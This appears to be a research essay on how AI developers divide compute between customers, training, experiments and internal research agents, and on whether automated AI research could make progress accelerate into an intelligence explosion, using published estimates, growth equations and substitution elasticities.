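# Compute for automated AI research and the stability of the AI race

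## How AI developers divide their computing power

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind make AI models by running enormous calculations on specialized chips, in data centers that hold tens of thousands of them. The industry calls this computing power *compute* and measures it in operations, hours of chip time or money. A developer needs compute to build a model and more each time someone uses it, and compute is in short supply.

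Over the past two years, AI developers have begun using their own models as *research agents*, which write code, launch experiments, monitor training and analyze results. These agents run on the same sort of chips that serve paying customers, so a developer has to decide how much compute to sell and how much to keep for building its next model. If research agents speed up AI research, compute used for them yields better models, which make better research agents, and the first developer to start this cycle might pull ahead of the others. But the effect might be modest, because experiments take time no matter how capable the agent designing them is. Developers have published only some of the numbers needed to tell which case is right.

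### Terms for AI that does AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development (AI R&D) into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analyzing the results. It defines *AI R&D automation* as the use of AI to carry out any part of this work, so the term covers both a model that only suggests hypotheses and a team of artificial researchers that handles every step. Companies may not automate this work as soon as they can. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI could match human researchers at equal cost while companies continue to employ people, because new tools spread slowly or regulation limits their use.

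*Recursive self-improvement* (RSI) is a less clearly defined term. It refers to AI systems improving their successors, which then improve theirs, but definitions differ on how much of the improving the AI must do. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a broad sense, in which AI only has to speed up the development of later AI. In this sense, RSI is under way wherever coding agents save researchers time. Favaro and Clark, whose 2026 definition Cunningham and colleagues discuss, reserve the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement, and no company has reached that point. When someone says RSI has begun, it therefore helps to ask which sense they mean.

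Cunningham and colleagues prefer the term *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning progress in AI that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. Most of the difficulty lies in the condition about outside inputs. AI has improved quickly for years while developers hired more people and bought many more chips each year, and that record can't show what would happen if the hiring and buying stopped. Full automation would not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration either, because progress can still slow down if each new idea is harder to find than the last.

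*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an *intelligence explosion* as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Economists sometimes use a much stricter definition. For Cunningham and colleagues, capabilities have to go to infinity in finite time. The looser definition is more useful for questions about competition, because an acceleration that falls well short of infinity could still transform world politics.

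*Race stability* is a condition in which no competitor gains by suddenly speeding up, cutting safety work or attacking a rival. The prospect of an intelligence explosion threatens this stability because a modest lead might become decisive, and a rival who expects this has a reason to act before it happens.

### Four uses of the same chips

A *final training run* produces a model that the developer releases. The model starts as a large set of adjustable numbers. The chips process huge amounts of text and practice problems, repeatedly adjusting the numbers to improve the model's output. A large run can take three months or more.

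Before that, researchers use *experiment compute* to find out what the final run should look like. They try an idea on a small model, then on a bigger one, and abandon most of what they try. They also train whole models that are never released. Experiment compute also covers safety tests, some of which are large. OpenAI dedicated over 700,000 chip-hours to an automated search for universal jailbreaks (prompts that reliably get a model past its safeguards), according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Each chip-hour is equivalent to an hour on an Nvidia A100, an older chip, so the search used about as much compute as a thousand A100s provide in a month.

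Running a trained model is called *inference*. *External inference* serves customers, such as a person asking ChatGPT a question or a bank whose software calls the model ten thousand times overnight. *Internal inference* serves the developer's own staff and agents. Both use the same calculation and differ only in who receives the output.

The four uses overlap. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and learns from the results, so much of this training consists of inference. Developers also run existing models to write *synthetic data*, text they then use to train new models. A research agent uses internal inference to generate text and experiment compute to run any experiments it launches, and the experiments may take far more compute than the text.

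The same chips can do all this because training and inference both consist mostly of calculations that can run in parallel, which AI chips do well, according to *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario AI 2027. What a chip does at a given time depends largely on which program the developer loads.

There is some direct evidence of how quickly developers can move chips between uses. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to higher-security research environments, after preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. According to the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), Astra's chip allocation fell by 59.2% over the following week within the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analyzed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss. These percentages imply that Astra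 had held roughly a quarter of the chips and that the total fell by only about 2%. These chips moved from one kind of research to another, though, and OpenAI has published no comparable record of chips moving between customers and research.

Some compute is harder to move between uses. Final training runs need very many chips with fast connections between them, and Dean doubted that OpenAI's chips in 2024, spread over several providers, were connected well enough across data centers to support a bigger run than the one he estimated. Specialized hardware will make moving compute harder still. OpenAI designed its first in-house chip, Jalapeño, for inference and planned to start deploying it by the end of 2026, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. Such a chip can switch from serving customers to running research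 agents in a moment, but would presumably help little with a training run. Compute is therefore easiest to move between internal and external inference.

### What an hour taken from customers costs

A developer that moves an hour of chip time from customers to its own agents pays the same rent on the chip but loses the revenue from that hour. The amount lost depends on which customer would have used it. OpenAI earns money from subscriptions, usage charges and advertising on free accounts, according to its *The work now within reach*. Displacing a free user's chat probably loses a little advertising revenue, much less than a company's coding agent brings in.

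Leaked figures are available for AI developers' "compute margin", the share of revenue from paying users that remains after the cost of running the models for them. Bergen (2025), in *OpenAI reports better margins on business sales amid push for AI dominance*, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's margin reached 70% in October 2025, up from 52% at the end of 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly dramatically improved its compute profit margins* gives an expected margin of 53% for Anthropic by the end of 2025.

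If a developer rents a chip for $2 an hour and earns a 70% margin, the rent is 30% of what customers pay, so an hour of serving them brings in about $6.67. A developer that gives the hour to its research agents instead forgoes the $6.67 and still owes the $2. At a 52% margin, it forgoes about $4.17. These figures are averages, and a sensible developer would cut its least valuable customer work first, so it would lose less revenue. If no customer is waiting, using the hour for research costs only the rent, which the developer owes anyway.

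In 2026, AI developers gave up revenue when they used chips internally, because customers were waiting for computing power. By May, an hour on an AI chip cost about 30% more than at the start of the year, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs and progress. Anthropic was so short of chips that it rented an entire data center, Colossus 1, and part of another from its competitor xAI, for up to $15 billion a year.

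### How the money divides

AI developers spend most of their R&D compute on work other than final training runs, which the popular division into training and serving customers leaves out. Denain and Wu (2026) show this in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They start from an earlier Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on final training runs of models it released. To see whether OpenAI was unusual, they looked at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that had to disclose their research compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

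| Developer | Period of spending | Research compute | Share on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese companies' total spending comes from their filings, but the cost of the final runs is an estimate. Denain and Wu took the number of operations in each training run and converted it into dollars:

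cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a real workload achieves. The estimates assume 15% to 35% utilization for ordinary training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. For example, a run of 10²⁴ operations on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second needs about 1.1 million chip-hours at 25% utilization, which cost about $2.2 million at $2 an hour. The estimated cost is proportional to the price and inversely proportional to utilization, so the shares in the table have wide error bars. MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because a large part of its training cost is a guess about one video model. Without that model's family, the share falls to about 12%, close to the other two.

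Denain and Wu had wondered whether followers would devote more of their budget to final training runs, since a follower can learn from the leaders what works and skip much of the searching. MiniMax fits that idea but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. All three spend most of their research money on something other than the final training runs for the models they release.

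The remaining 77% to 90% covers everything except final training runs, including experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and any inference the company's own researchers used. Any compute for research agents is somewhere in this share. The figures measure spending, not the amount of computation done. Chips stay busy during a final run, but those in an experimental cluster sit idle between jobs and during crashes and debugging, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the operations than of the money.

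In April 2025, Dean estimated how a leading developer divides its entire compute among different uses, calling the result a best guess and not an informed forecast. For 2024 he put 40% on training runs, 20% on synthetic data, 4% on research experiments, 33% on external deployment and 1% on running AI for research. His training figure is well above Epoch AI's figure of a tenth, partly because he counted all attempts at the next generation of models, whether or not they led to a release. His percentages are also shares of all compute, not just research compute. He guessed that running AI for research would take 4% in 2026 and about 6% in 2027. He expected the share to stop growing there because additional agents would have too few chips to test their ideas. He also expected research experiments to rise to 35% by late 2027 and external deployment to fall to 13%.

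All of these splits are out of date. The OpenAI estimate covers a year in which research agents hardly existed, and the Chinese filings end in mid-2025 and September 2025. OpenAI's total compute spending was reportedly $16 billion in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026. Nobody outside the company knows whether a tenth of the research portion still goes to final training runs.

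Epoch AI's figures for the developers' share of the world's compute are somewhat more recent, from the end of 2025. It counts different chips in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. It estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, or 10% to 15% of all the AI compute then in operation, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20%. Even with xAI and the frontier laboratories of Google and Meta included, the total was probably less than half. Google and Meta own far more compute than their laboratories use, but much of it runs advertising and recommendation systems or serves cloud customers.

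The leading developers therefore had room to grow without waiting for new chip factories. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year, while the world's was growing roughly threefold. A company whose fleet quadruples can give its research agents many more chips and still serve more customers. But developers can't keep outgrowing the world's supply indefinitely. Epoch AI works through a case in which the top two developers start with a fifth of world compute and keep quadrupling while the world triples. Their share reaches about two-fifths after two and a half years and 80% within five. Well before that, they would more often have to take chips away from serving customers to expand research.

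### What is known of compute for research agents

OpenAI has published more about its internal use of agents than anyone else, in the two editions of *Research acceleration*. An *agent-workday* is eight hours of an AI agent running. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, up from less than one before June. The November edition extended these figures, and the Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports a rise from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16.

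An agent-workday measures time, not output, so 5.7 agent-workdays aren't equivalent to 5.7 extra colleagues. Agents work faster than people on some tasks but fail at others. Without human help, they still fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks.

OpenAI also reports spending, calculated at its list prices for outside customers. The best public record for the early months is a chart in the September edition, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) describes. The September figures come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

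| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | about $50 | not given | Willison |
| June | about $150 | not given | Willison |
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 | OpenAI |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 | TechRadar |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 | OpenAI |

At $2,400 a day over 250 working days, the median researcher's total is $600,000 a year. The total for the researcher at the 90th percentile is $5.75 million. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

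The $600,000 is based on list prices, which include OpenAI's margin. If the 70% margin of October 2025 still held and applied to this kind of use, the compute behind the median researcher would cost OpenAI about $180,000 a year. Both conditions are uncertain, because the margin figure is a year old and covers subscriptions as well as usage-based sales. Costs can also change while list prices stay the same. According to The Tribune, OpenAI had one of its models help improve the serving software and cut the cost of serving by 20%. The $600,000 is a better estimate of the revenue OpenAI gives up by using the compute itself, but only if customers would have bought all that capacity at full price. The cost to OpenAI is probably between the two numbers.

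Growth rates are even harder to interpret. In July 2026 OpenAI said that internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months as a share of its research compute. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. It could have grown from 0.01% to 1%, which would leave research agents a minor item in the budget, or from 0.2% to 20%, which would put them among the company's largest uses of research compute. The same problem affects a figure in The Free Press Journal, a 124-fold rise since December in the agent output of the typical research employee. If spending rose in step with output, the $600 a day of August implies about $5 a day in December, which is so low that almost any regular use afterward would look like very fast growth.

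No leading developer publishes the share of its compute that goes to research agents. Cunningham and colleagues' table of evidence on each input to AI research lists inference's share of R&D spending as "No data available." Any estimate of how fast total research effort is growing depends on that share.

OpenAI's two percentiles imply a rough minimum for average use. If a tenth of researchers use at least $23,000 a day and the next four-tenths at least $2,400, the average is at least about $3,260 a day, or some $815,000 a year. For every thousand researchers, that is about $0.8 billion at list prices, or 1.6% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. At a cost of 30 cents per dollar of list price, the share is nearer 0.5%. The real figure could be several times higher, because the minimum assumes that none of the heaviest users went above $23,000, and a larger research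 staff would raise it in proportion. Dean's guess of 4% for 2026 is therefore not obviously wrong. The share of research compute alone would be higher still, since the $50 billion also pays for serving customers. These figures exclude the experiments that the agents launch, which appear in a different part of the budget.

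## How compute for automated research feeds back into faster progress

Research agents use a small part of a developer's compute today, but unlike the other uses of that compute, they can produce ways to get more work out of the same chips.

### One trip around the loop

Suppose a developer uses 1,000 chips to run research agents, and they eventually find a better algorithm. If the algorithm lets models run on less compute, the 1,000 chips can now run more agents. OpenAI made a gain of this kind when it cut serving costs by 20% with a model's help, which lets a given set of chips do 25% more work. If the algorithm instead makes training more efficient, the developer can train a more capable model with the compute it already has, and the 1,000 chips then run better agents. Either way, the developer has more or better agents for the next round of research without adding chips.

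Better chips would also strengthen the workforce, as would the additional chips bought with extra revenue from a better model. But factories and data centers take years to build, while a developer can use better software almost immediately. Chan and colleagues, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, therefore concentrate on what software improvements could do alone.

Many technologies help improve themselves. For example, engineers design computer chips with software that runs on earlier chips. Chan and colleagues argue that AI may be different because agents can take over a growing share of the research. While people still do half of the tasks, doubling the number of agents doesn't speed up that half. As the human share shrinks, each improvement in the agents speeds up more of the work that leads to the next improvement.

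### How many researchers the chips could run

Models read and write text in *tokens*, chunks that are often shorter than a word. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate on the order of 10¹³ tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's workday. Dividing one number by the other gives the size of the workforce:

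10¹³ tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, at a company with at most a few thousand human ones. Chan and colleagues allow for their figure for tokens per researcher-day being off by a factor of ten in either direction, so their range is 2 million to 200 million.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* gives a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's token output in two ways, from its chips and from ChatGPT's message traffic, and settled on about 19 trillion tokens a day. Converting tokens into human work is much less certain. People think at around 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens would equal 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used 800,000 to 8 million tokens for a day's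 worth of software tasks, which reduces the total to between 2.4 million and 24 million.

All these figures assume models that can do everything an expert researcher does and cost no more to run than the models of 2025. They also assume that OpenAI uses all its inference chips for research and serves no customers. If agents got a tenth of those chips, the 20 million would become 2 million.

OpenAI's usage suggests that an agent's workday takes far more compute than generating 500,000 tokens. The median and 90th-percentile spending that OpenAI reported for mid-August 2026 implies an average of at least $940 per researcher per day at list prices. That covered 3.1 agent-workdays, at about $300 each, whereas 500,000 output tokens cost $5 at GPT-5's price of $10 per million. Part of the gap comes from the cost of the text that agents read, and newer models may also cost more per token. If the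 whole gap reflected compute, the same chips would support about 330,000 automated researchers instead of 20 million. That would still be many times the research staff of any AI developer.

### When improvements compound

A large workforce doesn't guarantee that progress keeps speeding up, because good ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues weigh the two effects with an equation that economists use for innovation:

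dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and E is the effective amount of research labor. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra labor helps. At λ = 1, doubling the labor doubles the speed of improvement. Below 1, doubling the labor helps less, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) sets how much harder improvement becomes as the software gets better. Some gains are available only once, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it is trained on.

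When people do the research, E depends on hiring. Under full automation it depends on the software itself. If software twice as good lets a developer run twice as many agents, then E = kA, where k is a constant that depends on the number of chips. Putting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

(1/A) × dA/dt = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate increases with A only if λ is greater than β. Chan and colleagues define the *returns to research effort* as r = λ/β, so progress accelerates when r is above 1.

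*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives a more intuitive reading of r as the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles once. At r = 2, doubling effort eventually makes the software four times as good. The developer can then run four times as many agents, which is more than the initial doubling. At r = 0.5, doubling effort makes the software only 1.4 times as good, and each round adds less than the one before.

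Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency.

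| Doubling of software quality | Length in months | Months since the start | Pace afterward, compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 2.3 times |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14 | 3.9 times |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16 | 6.6 times |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17 | 11.4 times |

After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as today. If the table continued, software quality would reach infinity at about 19 months. Nobody expects that, so the equation must stop being accurate before then.

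The value of λ in this example is higher than economists usually assume. They take it to be at most 1, but here doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. If we keep r the same but set λ to 1, β falls to 0.72 and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. Progress still accelerates, because whether it does depends only on r.

### How well anyone knows r

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models by comparing growth in software efficiency with the number of papers published in each field. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, the 90% interval is 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold of 1. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so r could easily be below 1 in either.

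Counting papers is a crude way to measure research effort. Language models depend on ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a design feature that owes much to work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore also tried a measure based on OpenAI's compute and staff from 2022 to 2025. If software improves at a steady rate, r equals that rate divided by the growth of research inputs, each weighted by its share of spending. With their figures for annual growth (in natural logarithms) and a compute share of 0.67:

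r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This estimate is slightly below 1, even without accounting for experiment compute growing more slowly than the number of agents. It may be too low because it leaves out academic research, where inputs probably grew more slowly than at OpenAI. But it shows that the answer can depend on the choice of data.

The estimates of r could also be too high or too low for other reasons. Developers bought much more compute throughout the years the data cover, and some improvements that look like better software may have worked only because of the extra chips. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training and better tools for agents, and these omissions would make them too low.

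It is also unclear what A should measure. Existing estimates use training efficiency, but the number of agents a developer can run depends on inference efficiency, and research on the two may have different returns. A more capable model may also be more useful than extra copies of a weaker one, since many mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one excellent researcher has. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates the returns to efficiency from the returns to capability, then combines them into a single "binding" return. In its model, an intelligence explosion occurs only if the binding return is above 1.

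Most central estimates are above 1, but I would not conclude much from this because the intervals are wide and the estimate based on a leading developer's own inputs is just below 1.

### The one-off gain from moving compute

A developer can also speed up its research by moving chips from serving customers to running research agents. This raises k in the growth equation but leaves r unchanged. Doubling the agents' compute multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ at any given level of software quality, which is 1.4 times if λ is 0.5 and 2.6 times if λ is 1.4. If r is above 1, the acceleration happens sooner, and at λ = 1.4 doubling the compute shortens the example's 17 months to about six and a half. If r is below 1, progress jumps and then slows down.

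A developer that moves compute to AI research agents soon runs out of compute to move. If the agents start with 4% of its compute, it can double their share four times, to 64%, but a fifth doubling would take more compute than it has. Once it has none left to move, the agent workforce can grow only through new chips or better software. The developer keeps whatever its agents discovered, so moving compute may give it a lasting head start, but can't keep progress accelerating.

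The equation also becomes unrealistic for very large increases in the number of researchers. If a company replaced 2,000 human researchers with 20 million equally good agents overnight, progress would become about 400,000 times as fast according to the equation with λ = 1.4. Software quality would then double every 30 seconds, which is less time than most experiments take to run. Ho and Whitfill similarly object that even with unlimited brilliant researchers, experiments take time to finish and some discoveries have to come before others.

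Chan and colleagues avoid this problem by starting their example at today's pace, which leaves out any initial jump from the larger workforce. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* also isolates the compounding, using a simulation that holds compute constant and lets research labor grow in proportion to software quality.

### A threshold for partly automated research

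The test of whether r is above 1 assumes full automation. Cunningham and colleagues have a test that also works while people still do much of the research. It uses *elasticities*, which measure how strongly one thing responds to another: an elasticity of 2 means that 1% more of an input yields 2% more output. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three of them:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

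The product describes one pass through the feedback loop. More efficient algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and the extra effort yields more efficient algorithms. If a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of more than 1%, the acceleration sustains itself.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. On past trends, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 ECI points. To keep the feedback loop going, a 7-point gain would have to roughly triple research effort, or increase it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the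 newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain per point, they start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold *uplift*, meaning that they consider themselves four times as productive with AI as without it. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, the uplift would have been more than ninefold.

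The 9% is probably too high for the period as a whole. People tend to overrate how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers did. Research also speeds up by less than the engineers do, because it needs experiments as well as labor.

But an average over 16 points may not show a recent rise. Suppose the first eight points had made engineers 1.3 times as productive and the next eight had multiplied that by 3.1. The total increase would still be fourfold, but each of the later points would have raised productivity by 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing.

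The threshold is uncertain too. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but one of the estimates they list is tenfold. With that figure and the same growth in inputs, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7% per point, below their 9%. Their calculation is therefore modest evidence that the loop was too weak to sustain itself over this period, and little evidence of how close it is to doing so now.

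### The share of spending that agents would need

Cunningham and colleagues also offer a way to estimate the middle elasticity, the response of research effort (R) to AI capability (C), from a developer's budget:

ε(R,C) = γ × S_K

S_K is the share of all research spending, including salaries and experiments, that goes to inference for research agents. The exponent γ (gamma) converts an agent's quality into an equivalent quantity of agents. At γ = 0.3, a one-point rise on the ECI has the same effect as running about 35% more copies of the old agent. At γ = 0.15, it has the same effect as running about 16% more.

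An input's share of spending shows how strongly research effort responds to it, assuming companies try to get the most research for their money. Such a company keeps shifting its budget between people, experiments and agents until an extra dollar would add the same amount of research effort whichever one it went to. At that point, if an input takes 20% of the budget, 1% more of it raises total research effort by 0.2%.

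Cunningham and colleagues put γ at about 0.15 to 0.3 but don't work out what share of spending would meet their threshold. The unrounded threshold is 1 ÷ 6.5, or 0.154, so S_K has to be greater than 0.154 ÷ γ. At γ = 0.3, agents' inference would have to be more than 51% of all research spending. At γ = 0.2 it would have to be more than 77%, and at γ = 0.15 more than 100%, which is impossible.

OpenAI's usage figures are compatible with agents taking a few percent of research spending (S_K). At a share of 5%, the formula implies that each ECI point adds only 0.75% to 1.5% to research effort, at most a tenth of the threshold. The engineers' survey implies 9%, which the formula would give only if agents already took 30% to 60% of research spending. Either the engineers greatly overrate how much agents help them, or the formula understates what better agents contribute.

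The formula is doubtful because it assumes that developers already divide their budgets in the best way. But OpenAI increased the share of its research compute spent on internal coding inference 100-fold in six months. A company that changes its spending so quickly had probably been spending too little on agents. If so, the agents' contribution is larger than their share of the budget.

The evidence for the range of γ is also weak. Cunningham and colleagues derived the range from a 2023 study, which predates today's research agents, by dividing estimates from different tasks and model generations. If a new model can do work that no number of copies of an older model could do, γ should be higher. At γ = 1, a share of 15% would be enough.

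The formula also leaves out gains in inference efficiency, which let the same chips run more agents. If each 1% gain in training efficiency came with a 1% gain in inference efficiency, the condition would become S_K × (6.5γ + 1) > 1, and the share needed would fall to between 34% and 51%. Cunningham and colleagues think this second route is currently weak. In a test by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements early on, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run.

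The calculation is most useful for identifying what to monitor. Spending on agents would probably have to become a large part of research budgets before the loop could sustain itself, unless better models are worth much more to researchers than the 2023 figures imply. Agents also need compute for experiments, so S_K would stay well below 100% even with full automation.

### The time between rounds

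Agents help to design a new model, the developer trains and tests it, and only then can better agents start on the next one. The growth equation leaves out this delay and treats progress as continuous, as if every discovery improved the agents immediately. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one such cycle the *generation time*. It can be seconds when an agent rewrites the software that surrounds it, months when a developer trains a new model from scratch, and decades when engineers develop a new way of making chips.

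Ord shows that capability can't reach infinity by any fixed date if every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, because only a limited number of rounds fit before that date and each adds a finite amount. Reaching infinity requires the rounds to shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period. Ord cites a 1985 example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI does the work of doubling computing speed. The first doubling takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings are finished after four years. If the rounds instead took one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length would grow without limit, and capability would not reach infinity by any fixed date.

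A minimum generation time still allows very fast growth. Ord considers it plausible that growth in an intelligence explosion would start as exponential, at a rate set by human researchers. As agents took over, each generation would take less time and the growth rate would climb. Once generations couldn't get any shorter, growth would become exponential again at a much higher rate, then level off as capability neared some limit.

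This puts the 17-month example in doubt, especially toward the end. Its ninth doubling takes about two weeks, far less than a large training run takes. To keep to that schedule, a developer would have to train models much faster or find ways to keep improving an existing model without retraining it.

Ord's analysis also implies that comparing 9% with 15% gives limited evidence about whether growth will eventually explode, because that depends on the loop's whole course and a measurement covers only a short stretch. The loop may later cross the threshold in either direction, strengthening as agents take on more tasks or weakening as ideas run out. Measurements of AI capability are also noisy, so if the true value is near the threshold, it will be very hard to tell which side it is on.

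Whether AI progress as a whole looks steady or accelerating can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs, for example, have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the usual rating system, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

Ord adds that progress can be dangerous even if it stops accelerating. If automation made AI research ten times as fast and it then got no faster, each year would still bring as much progress as human researchers alone would make in a decade.

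## What could limit the speed-up

The growth equation includes only the labor of researchers, but research also needs experiments. A developer with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between running AI agents that do research and running experiments.

### Agents or experiments

How much this matters depends on how well extra research labor can make up for missing experiments. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, labor and experiments are *substitutes*, and a team short of chips can compensate by choosing its experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, they are *complements*, and extra labor soon achieves little without extra experiments.

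Let K be experiment compute and L the agents' labor, both starting at 1 and equally important. The usual formula for their combined research effort is:

effort = (½ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 1 this becomes the square root of K × L. Suppose the agents' labor grows a hundredfold while experiment compute stays the same.

| σ | Research effort afterward | Ceiling with unlimited labor |
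|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 30 | none |

The formula also shows how much research effort a developer loses by moving chips from experiments to agents. If it starts with 100 chips split evenly between the two and moves 40 to agents, its research effort falls by 64% at σ = 0.5 but only 20% at σ = 2.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. The more compute per employee a company buys in response, the more easily it can presumably substitute one for the other. This gives an equation in which σ is the slope:

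ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

Here K is research compute, H is headcount, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34) from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Labor and compute therefore look like strong substitutes.

But researchers may need experiments close in size to the best models, and those models kept growing. In another version, Whitfill and Wu divided research compute by training compute to count how many near-frontier experiments a company could run. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

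The two versions give different results because one uses the price of an operation and the other uses the price of a frontier experiment. If the price of an operation halves while frontier models need ten times as many operations, a frontier experiment costs five times as much. Companies shifted their spending from wages toward compute throughout the period. They seem to have been replacing labor with compute if compute was getting cheaper, or paying more for experiments they couldn't do without if experiments were getting more expensive.

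If labor and compute are substitutes, an intelligence explosion requires only that r be above 1. If they are complements, a fixed amount of experiment compute caps research effort no matter how many agents there are. Software progress could then explode only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. But in that case a constant number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI's help, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

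Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took the ratio from a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. This assumes the number of frontier experiments stayed constant, so the data could not show whether companies ran fewer of them as the price rose. The estimate without frontier experiments uses somewhat better data, but adding training compute to the equation changed the answer, which should not have happened if that estimate were correct.

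Developers may also find ways around a shortage of experiments. Researchers already use tests on small models to predict how large ones will behave. If agents learned to make equally good predictions from models a tenth of the size, the same chips would yield ten times as many useful experiments. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. They don't help in the frontier version, because the developer also uses them to train a stronger frontier model, which the experiments then have to match. A developer could avoid this by holding its largest model fixed for a while and using the saved compute to run more experiments.

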